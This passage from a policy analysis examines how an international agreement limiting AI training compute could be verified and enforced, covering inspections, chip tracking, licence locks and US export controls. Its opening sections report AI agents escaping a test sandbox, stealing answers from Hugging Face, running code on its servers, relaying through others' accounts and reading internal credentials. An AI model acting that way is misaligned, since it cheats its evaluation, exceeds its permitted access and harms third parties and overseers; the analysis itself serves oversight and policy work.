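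OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and had broken out of their isolated environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. This was briefly a small, hidden takeover of compute, although its purpose was to get test answers rather than chips for training.

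Attribution came only four days after disclosure, but conditions were unusually good because the company responsible had the records and chose to come forward. Hugging Face could see thousands of the agents' actions on its own systems but did not know whose agents they were. The agents had also used other people's accounts, one of them as a relay for outgoing traffic, so an outsider following the trail might first have reached an innocent account holder. OpenAI was also not the only plausible suspect. In the following weeks, according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

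OpenAI did not publish its full account, a technical report, until 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded 19 July, when, according to Axios, the agents identified a vulnerability in a machine underlying their test environment. It would also have excluded the warning signs from weeks before the breach. An agreement's investigators should be free to choose which dates they examine.

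The other incident shows a much longer delay. On 10 September the Australian government received a report of access on 18 June, 84 days earlier, to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It is unclear from these dates when anyone first noticed the access, so the delay may combine slow detection with slow reporting. In 84 days a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, would complete nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times the total at which MIRI would ban training.

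### When nobody gave the order

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stated that no human directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But OpenAI's staff had set the conditions for the attack by giving the models a test that prompted them to find complex ways of breaking into systems, and by running it without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The intrusion was an accident in that nobody wanted it, but the company could have prevented it.

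The law of state responsibility deals with organs, persons and groups of persons, and an AI agent is none of these, so attribution would naturally start with whoever ran the agent. If agents belonging to a defence ministry took over foreign servers against instructions, the state would probably be responsible under the rule on disobedient officials, although no international court appears to have decided such a case. If the agents belonged to a private developer, Article 8 would again require proof that the state had instructed, directed or controlled the developer. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the American government did so in July.

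A duty to "ensure" that no undeclared cluster exists would cover both cases, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Intentions would still affect the penalty, so a state that had ordered a secret training run could falsely blame runaway software.

Prompt reporting would help investigators distinguish real accidents from false claims of accident. If Anyone Builds It includes a rule that a party which discovers a forbidden training run must halt it and report it. An operator's claim of an accident is believable if it reports within a day and hands over complete records, but not if it stays silent for months. The records also have to be out of the AI agents' reach. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Investigators could rely more on copies kept by someone other than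 the operator.

### From suspicion to a finding

An agreement needs a procedure that turns one government's suspicion into a conclusion other governments accept. In the book's draft treaty, a concerned party first notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser finds the explanation unsatisfactory, it can turn to a 15-member Executive Council. The council can ask the treaty's technical staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and suggest a solution. It can also order a challenge inspection. The suspected state must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The council then decides by majority whether a violation took place.

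A party can request an inspection without asking for clarification first. If it does ask first, six days may pass before inspectors enter, even if the council decides at once. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would still have more than three weeks left after six days. The power to search vehicles matters because somebody could load a few dozen servers into a lorry well within 24 hours.

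*If Anyone Builds It* limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory, unless the council changes the number. In the false-alarm example, one test flags about 54 sites. If all were in one country, 20 inspections would uncover fewer than two covert clusters on average. If two independent tests both had to flag a site, only six or seven sites would qualify, about four of them covert, and inspectors could visit them all.

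MIRI based its draft's procedure on that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The three texts differ mainly in the vote.

| | MIRI's draft | If Anyone Builds It | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request for clarification | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| Vote on a challenge inspection | Unanimous approval, initially by the United States and China | Approval by a majority of 15 members | Goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council object within 12 hours |
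| Can the suspect block it alone? | Yes, if it is on the council | No | No |

The convention makes it very easy to start a challenge inspection, yet no member is known to have requested one in almost 30 years. Perhaps the threat of inspection has been enough to make states settle their doubts in private. Or perhaps governments fear that an inspection that finds nothing will embarrass them, expose their sources and provoke a demand in return. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violating the convention without requesting a challenge inspection of any of them, which supports the second explanation. A compute agreement could reduce this reluctance by letting its technical staff propose inspections, so that no single government has to make the accusation. The book's draft partly does this, since its council can act on the staff's own analysis.

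### Vetoes, secret evidence and refused access

The book's draft avoids the veto that MIRI's draft gives the United States and China. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, but eight votes out of 15 can approve an inspection of any of them. This is better for enforcement, but a great power may refuse to join a body that can outvote it. A veto does not necessarily prevent a response, because both drafts let a state act on "credible evidence" and have the council review the action afterwards. When the council is deadlocked, the accuser may act on suspicion without any agreed finding of fact.

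The international response to chemical attacks in Syria suggests a way around part of this problem. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the convention's own organisation identify the perpetrators. A compute agreement could give its own organisation that power from the start. The organisation's experts would publish what they found and how confident they were, and governments would decide how to respond.

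Secret intelligence poses a different problem, because council members may have to vote on evidence they are not allowed to see. Both drafts set up an office that receives intelligence from member states and keeps it confidential. The intelligence is most useful for deciding where to inspect. What inspectors find can then serve as the proof, and the source stays hidden. This fails if the violator has already moved the chips, or if only one government could have known about the site, since the inspection would then reveal the source.

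A suspect may also refuse to let inspectors in. *If Anyone Builds It* has no separate clause on refusal, so the council would have to treat it as an ordinary violation. But a refusal does not prove that a state is hiding anything forbidden, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors showed.

How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states refuse. If operators of covert sites turn inspectors away 80% of the time and operators of innocent sites do so 20% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds that a site is covert by four. This raises the probability from 8% to 27% for a site that one source has flagged, and from 62% to 87% for a site that two independent sources have flagged.

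An agreement could also attach a consequence to refusing inspectors entry, whatever is in the building. The book's draft already requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Applied to a closed site, this rule would require the state to cut the power until it let inspectors in. Satellites or electricity records could help confirm that the power was off.

Innocent states would have less reason to refuse inspections if the inspections revealed less. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment, as long as it shows in another way that it is complying. If such protections cut refusals at innocent sites from 20% to 5%, a refusal at a site with a single flag would raise the probability that the site is covert to 59%.

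## Denying the gain: tracking, locking and disabling chips

Finding out who broke an agreement can take weeks, while a forbidden training run may take only days. Chips that stop working when diverted can stop the violation before the other parties have identified the culprit or agreed on a penalty. In 2022 Russian troops reportedly took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that it had been locked remotely. The lock worked without anyone identifying the soldiers, though they could still have sold the machines for parts.

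Such measures can deter even a violator who expects to escape discovery. Suppose a secret project would bring a gain of 100 and cost 10 in chips, buildings and staff. If locks on the chips make it fail more than 90% of the time, it loses money on average, even without inspectors or penalties. Locking or disabling an innocent owner's chips by mistake also does less damage than wrongful sanctions, provided the owner can quickly get them running again.

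The table lists six measures and what each would do on the four routes to covert seizure.

| Measure | Hidden build-up | Hidden access | Hidden repurposing | Hidden takeover | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Shows which chips are missing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Records, and ideally a secret key in each chip | Possible now |
| Location checks | Flag chips that move or fall silent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Secret keys, firmware and nearby servers | Tested on H100s |
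| Expiring licences | Stop diverted chips | Help if renewal depends on the user | Help if renewal depends on the work | Help only if someone notices before renewal | A lock the owner can't remove | Research |
| Link limits | Cap the size of a cluster | Cap the size of a cluster | Cap the size of a cluster | Cap the size of a cluster | Secure links, probably in new chips | Research |
| Jointly monitored sites | Miss chips that never arrive | Allow checks on tenants | Let inspectors stop the run | Let inspectors stop the run | Buildings, seals and resident inspectors | Nuclear precedents |
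| Remote disabling | Stops chips that stay connected | Stops the run once found | Stops the run once found | Stops the run, at the owner's expense | A connection and a lock the owner can't remove | Simple in software, hard to secure |

Several of these are hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into chips or their network equipment to serve a policy goal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some may need only new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Making them withstand a skilled attacker who owns the chip is much harder.

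### Registering each chip

A registry starts at the factory, where the manufacturer records an identity for every chip. A secret key stored inside the chip is better than a serial number, which anyone can copy onto a dummy. Each later holder reports receiving the chip and passing it on, until a data centre confirms it has installed the chip. If a distributor reports sending 500 chips and the data centre reports receiving 400, inspectors know where to start asking about the other 100.

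A chip may now pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described this chain to Tavenner in the October 2026 interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The interview cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because researchers extrapolate from known smuggling schemes.

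The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner (CNAS 2025). This would be close to a registry and would need no new hardware. But a shell company could still report that its chips are in Malaysia after sending them elsewhere, so somebody has to check the entries against the chips.

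### What a delayed reply proves

The most promising way to check a chip's location remotely is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled there and back, so it had at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space, so the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Inspectors can use the lower limit only if they know the signal went by fibre, because a cheater might use radio links, which are almost as fast as light in empty space. The real distance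 is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

A cheater can make a chip look farther from the server than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. The check can therefore prove that a chip is close to a permitted place, but a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, even a one-millisecond reply would leave some doubt. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, and according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, tampering would show up as a suspiciously wide area.

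GPS is more precise but less useful here. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. A smuggler would have to move the whole group. That might stop a thief stealing a few servers, but not a government that controls the building.

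Tracking chips by ping depends on each chip's key staying secret. If an attacker extracts the key, a small device at the permitted site can respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away. A chip can also stop responding. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in warehouses, and suggests combining them with video and on-site inspections. Chips in military data centres cut off from the internet wouldn't respond either, even if they were all where they should be.

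A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore help against hidden build-up, but not against the three routes in which the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

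### CSET's assessment of cost and value

In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assessed location verification as a way to enforce American export controls. It compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating chips remotely, including pings. Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

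The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of pings and physical inspections. Tavenner reports that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That makes a strong case for starting with pings, though all the scenarios come from the same model and share its assumptions. The result also covers only relative cost, so pings could still miss most diverted chips.

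CSET concluded that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". A more optimistic 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Somebody would also have to keep the registry up to date and visit suspicious sites, which is probably harder than writing the software.

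CSET expects location verification mainly to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Suppose that 1% of a million registered chips are not reporting for innocent reasons, and that smugglers have diverted another 5,000, which are also not reporting. Only a third of the 15,000 non-reporting chips have then been diverted. But if one customer's 5,000 chips all stop reporting in the same week, investigators have an obvious place to start. CSET also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise called the amount of smuggling it would deter "unknowable".

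CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. Companies could choose their own method during a trial period, after which BIS might impose one. CSET also recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest. An agreement with China would need an operator that Beijing also trusted, and BIS certification would not guarantee that.

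### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, is the nearest thing to such a system in commercial use. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can use the results to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are.

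The software works on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the two newer generations support attestation, in which the hardware signs a report about itself that others can check, so a report from an H100 deserves less trust. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that an attacker with enough resources could fake a chip's location. It also cites CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart.

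Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure. It would be about one in 200 of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who ignore it. The company has also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery and to apply the new American remote-access rules worldwide.

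The Chip Security Act may soon require more. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, but accounts differ on what that version requires. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not require tracking technology or remote shutdown and that it accepted existing business security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a release from another House committee, said that it required location verification.

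By early December the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers of both parties pushed to add several chip bills to the annual defence act after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act. According to Eastland, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

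CSET found inventory tools less secure than pings, so the word "or" would let a company comply using the weaker method unless the Commerce Department ruled it out. The bill also requires only tracking, so a diverted chip would raise an alarm but keep working. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the bill, quotes text from an earlier version saying that nothing in it requires a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

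### Chips that need permission to run

An expiring licence would make a diverted chip stop by itself. The licensing body signs a short message that names the chip and sets how much work it may do. The chip checks the signature, counts the work it does, and stops or runs very slowly once it reaches the limit. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing, since the chip needs no permanent connection. Staff at an isolated military site could carry in new licences on a disk.

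A shorter licence leaves a violator less to gain. The table shows the most computation that diverted H100s could do before their licences expired, assuming the same 40% utilisation as earlier and that the violator took the chips just after a renewal.

| Length of licence | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
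| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

With monthly licences, 10,000 diverted chips could exceed the limits of both MIRI and Al Ramiah. Daily licences would keep them below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but a one-day failure at the licensing body would then shut down every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and banks. A treaty with a limit of 10^27 FLOP could use much longer licences and avoid most of that risk.

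Licences do less against a violator who leaves the chips where they are. An intruder in a data centre or a tenant with a false name uses the owner's licence. To stop them, the licensing body would have to get reliable answers before each renewal about who had used the chips and for what.

With remote disabling, the chip instead runs until it receives a signed order to stop. Honest users prefer this because an outage at the licensing body doesn't affect them. But violators can block the order by disconnecting the chip. Remote disabling is therefore most useful for rented chips, which must stay connected for distant customers to use them.

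Both kinds of lock have to withstand attack by an owner who may have years to break them. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed it on most of the affected cards. These consumer products had less protection than a treaty would demand, but the people attacking them were hobbyists and small firms rather than governments.

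O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering by states as an open problem. A lock's value depends largely on whether breaking one chip helps to break the rest. If each chip takes $5,000 of laboratory work to unlock, unlocking 10,000 costs $50 million, and some will probably be ruined. But the lock is almost worthless if unlocking one chip yields a program that unlocks them all.

### Limiting the links between chips

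Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, so an agreement could limit those connections instead. Each chip would encrypt its traffic and exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of partners. Small sets could still run existing models for customers, but chips a violator collected from many sources would not work together as one large cluster.

How much of the gain this denies depends on the size of the set. At 40% utilisation, 256 H100s would need about 113 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about three years to reach 10^25. A limit of 256 would therefore be fairly strong under Al Ramiah's ban but weak under MIRI's. It would apply on all four routes, because the chip enforces it no matter who gives the instructions.

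Distributed training is the obvious way around limits on the links between groups of chips. Rahman found it cheap for small runs and very expensive for large ones. Link limits would force a violator to use this less efficient method even inside a single building, though the connections between groups there might be better than the internet links in Rahman's model. The limits make violations more expensive but don't prevent small ones.

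### Putting chips under joint watch

Agreements can also require joint monitoring of the building that houses the chips. Inspectors from several countries live nearby, seal the server racks, watch the power supply and can have the chips switched off. MIRI's draft would require this for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Joint monitoring is the only one of the six measures that works on existing chips without relying on anything inside them, and it lets a rival's own inspectors see that the chips are still there.

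The weakness of monitoring is that the host country can remove the monitors by force. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled its inspectors. It later said that it had extracted plutonium from 8,000 spent fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring. Monitoring had made it difficult to divert the rods secretly, so North Korea acted openly. Other governments knew at once but did not stop it.

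Licences could make such a break less rewarding. If a host seized a site with 100,000 H100s on seven-day licences, it could complete at most 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the chips stopped, unless it had learned to break the locks. Rivals could also put their largest sites in countries that neither controls. Either rival would then have to invade to seize the chips, but it would also have to trust the host with its most valuable computers, and many governments would refuse.

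### Old chips and home-made chips

Most chips in use today have none of these locks. Transformer reports that location checks have been demonstrated on H100s, so new firmware could bring some existing chips into a tracking scheme. But a violator would not install the firmware, so an agreement would have to treat chips without it as undeclared.

Old chips will remain a risk even as companies install new ones, because a violator needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's supply. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would supply only an eighth of the total after three years, but 10,000 working H100s could still complete 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Until the old chips wear out, they have to go into monitored sites, or inspectors have to find them by the slower methods, such as satellite images and power records.

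Domestic production creates a more lasting gap. American law can require features in Nvidia's chips but not in those that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Strict rules could speed up the move to other suppliers. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at UCLA, told Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. A treaty faces the same difficulty whichever country makes the chips, because locks cover all new chips only if every factory installs them and admits inspectors who can check.

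### China's objection to Nvidia's chips

China has already objected to chips that can be tracked or shut down remotely. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

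Nvidia denied the allegation. In a statement on 5 August, its chief security officer rejected "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" altogether, arguing that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers. Sixteen months later, the company is making location software compulsory for many foreign customers. The software reports on chips without disabling them, so the requirement doesn't quite contradict the statement, but it is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

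Beijing also had commercial reasons to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, so its complaint may not have been purely about security. The worry is still reasonable, because a country whose banks, hospitals and army depend on foreign chips would be taking a large risk if a rival could switch the chips off during a crisis. American buyers would feel the same about chips that Beijing could disable. Defenders of location checks reply that a ping reveals nothing about the data on a chip and can't stop the chip from working. That answers the objection to tracking but not to locks.

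### Sharing the key

The usual reply to these fears is to divide control of the lock among several parties. Each holds a key, and the chip carries out a command only if enough of them sign it. The method is well established. The internet's naming system has protected its master key this way since 2010. At either of the two sites that hold the key, nobody can use it unless at least three of seven trusted volunteers take part.

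Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of having its key stolen, and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to renew licences. If these events are independent, the number of signatures required changes both the risk that thieves get enough keys to issue licences and the risk that wrongful refusals block renewal.

| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that refusals stop honest chips |
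|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Three of five looks best in this example, but real key-holders aren't independent. If three of the five are American allies, China will regard their keys as a single key controlled by Washington. The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls, had the same defect. Two agencies each held half of the key that would let investigators listen in, but both belonged to the executive branch. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could also bypass the key system, and the government later abandoned the plan. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning in 2025.

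If the United States and China are the only two holders and both have to sign an order to disable chips, a suspect can refuse and keep its own running. If both have to sign each renewal instead, the suspect can't keep its chips running alone, but either country can shut down the other's honest data centres by refusing to sign on a pretext. A partial remedy is for each signature to renew every declared chip in both countries at once. A government that refused to sign would then stop its own chips too, so it would probably refuse only when seriously alarmed, though it might also hesitate when it had good reason for alarm.

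The locks make matters worse if the violator alone holds the licence key. If Washington controlled the licences for all Nvidia chips and secretly started a forbidden training run, it could license its own chips without limit. If China found out and prepared to catch up, Washington could stop renewing the licences for chips in China. Preventing this requires shared control of both the licence key and firmware signing, because whoever can sign new firmware can replace the program that checks the licences. Nvidia could then no longer issue an urgent security update by itself.

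The country that makes the chips might also build in a secret second key. Inspectors could look for one by opening chips picked at random from the production line and comparing them with the agreed design. If 1% of chips had the hidden key, opening 300 would give a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in 1,000 had it, the chance would be 26%. Raising it to 95% would mean opening, and so destroying, about 3,000 chips, worth about $94 million at MIRI's price. At one in 1,000, a batch of a million chips would include 1,000 with the hidden key, which could complete 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

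## Penalties: trade controls, sanctions and treaty remedies

If locks and inspections fail, the other parties can still impose penalties. The closest working example is American enforcement of export controls on AI chips, in which the US government refuses licences, blacklists companies and prosecutes smugglers. These controls are one state's law rather than an agreement: China never consented to them, nobody inspects the United States in return, and they are meant to preserve an American lead, not hold both sides to a limit. But their enforcement shows how long a government can take to act on a suspicion about chips, and how much the penalty then achieves.

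### Megaspeed, from first suspicion to blacklist

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's estimate that it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. At MIRI's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy some 147,000 of them. American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) takes the early dates from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments:

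- In 2024 American authorities opened an investigation into possible export-control violations.
- In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.
- On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American exporters may not supply without a licence.

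The official penalty therefore came about 17 months after Megaspeed's supplier stopped selling to it, and two to three years after the investigation began. In 17 months, a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Why Commerce took so long to blacklist Megaspeed is disputed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025, and that Democratic lawmakers had opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the investigation. The Justice Department had meanwhile taken the lead in a criminal case, which can be a reason to delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would force a listing decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

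Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with American export controls and has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips. The listing doesn't directly contradict this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the official text cites a "significant risk" of diversion but never states that any occurred. Commerce can act on a risk because mistakenly blacklisting one company does less harm than, for example, embargoing an innocent country. Investigations in Singapore and the United States continue.

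Experts also disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he thinks the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, rejects that reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS's position, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and the listing means that BIS will refuse licences by default.

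Whoever is right, the listing restricts new supplies. Chips that Megaspeed installed earlier can keep running, although spare parts will be harder to get. The listing also does not automatically cover new subsidiaries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended a rule that would extend Entity List limits to affiliates of listed companies. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension until 10 January 2027.

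### Smuggled servers and rented chips

Unlike a blacklist, prosecution threatens individuals with prison. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server manufacturer Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024 onwards, and that the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. It does not charge Super Micro. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations in court.

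If the accusation is true, the dummies fooled auditors who counted boxes. Requiring each chip to prove its identity with a secret key, as location verification does, should have exposed them. The charges came about two years after the alleged scheme began, so here too the threat of punishment came long after the chips had arrived.

According to a disputed claim, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Thailand. Even if it did, this may not have been illegal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Washington then changed its position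 in November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

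The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit, as would four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system.

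An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, including through digital links. A Chinese developer that rented 500 H100s at each of two such sites would be over the limit. It is less clear whether the limit would apply if the developer rented the same number of chips from two unconnected companies and linked them with its own software, which is how an evader might use distributed training.

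The rule also makes chip sellers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. A seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its tenants, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers tenants from unrestricted countries if they train or provide models for a restricted company. If the data centre can't or won't supply this information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before proceeding. This resembles the consequence for refusing inspectors, discussed earlier.

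Licensing obligations continue after chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original import. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Ten thousand H100s could complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The 90 days let honest operators adjust, but a tenant that expects to lose its chips has a reason to finish training before the deadline.

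Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the tenant is, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS will also consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule puts some responsibility on the governments of countries that host the chips, much as a treaty duty to "ensure" compliance would, although those governments never agreed to it.

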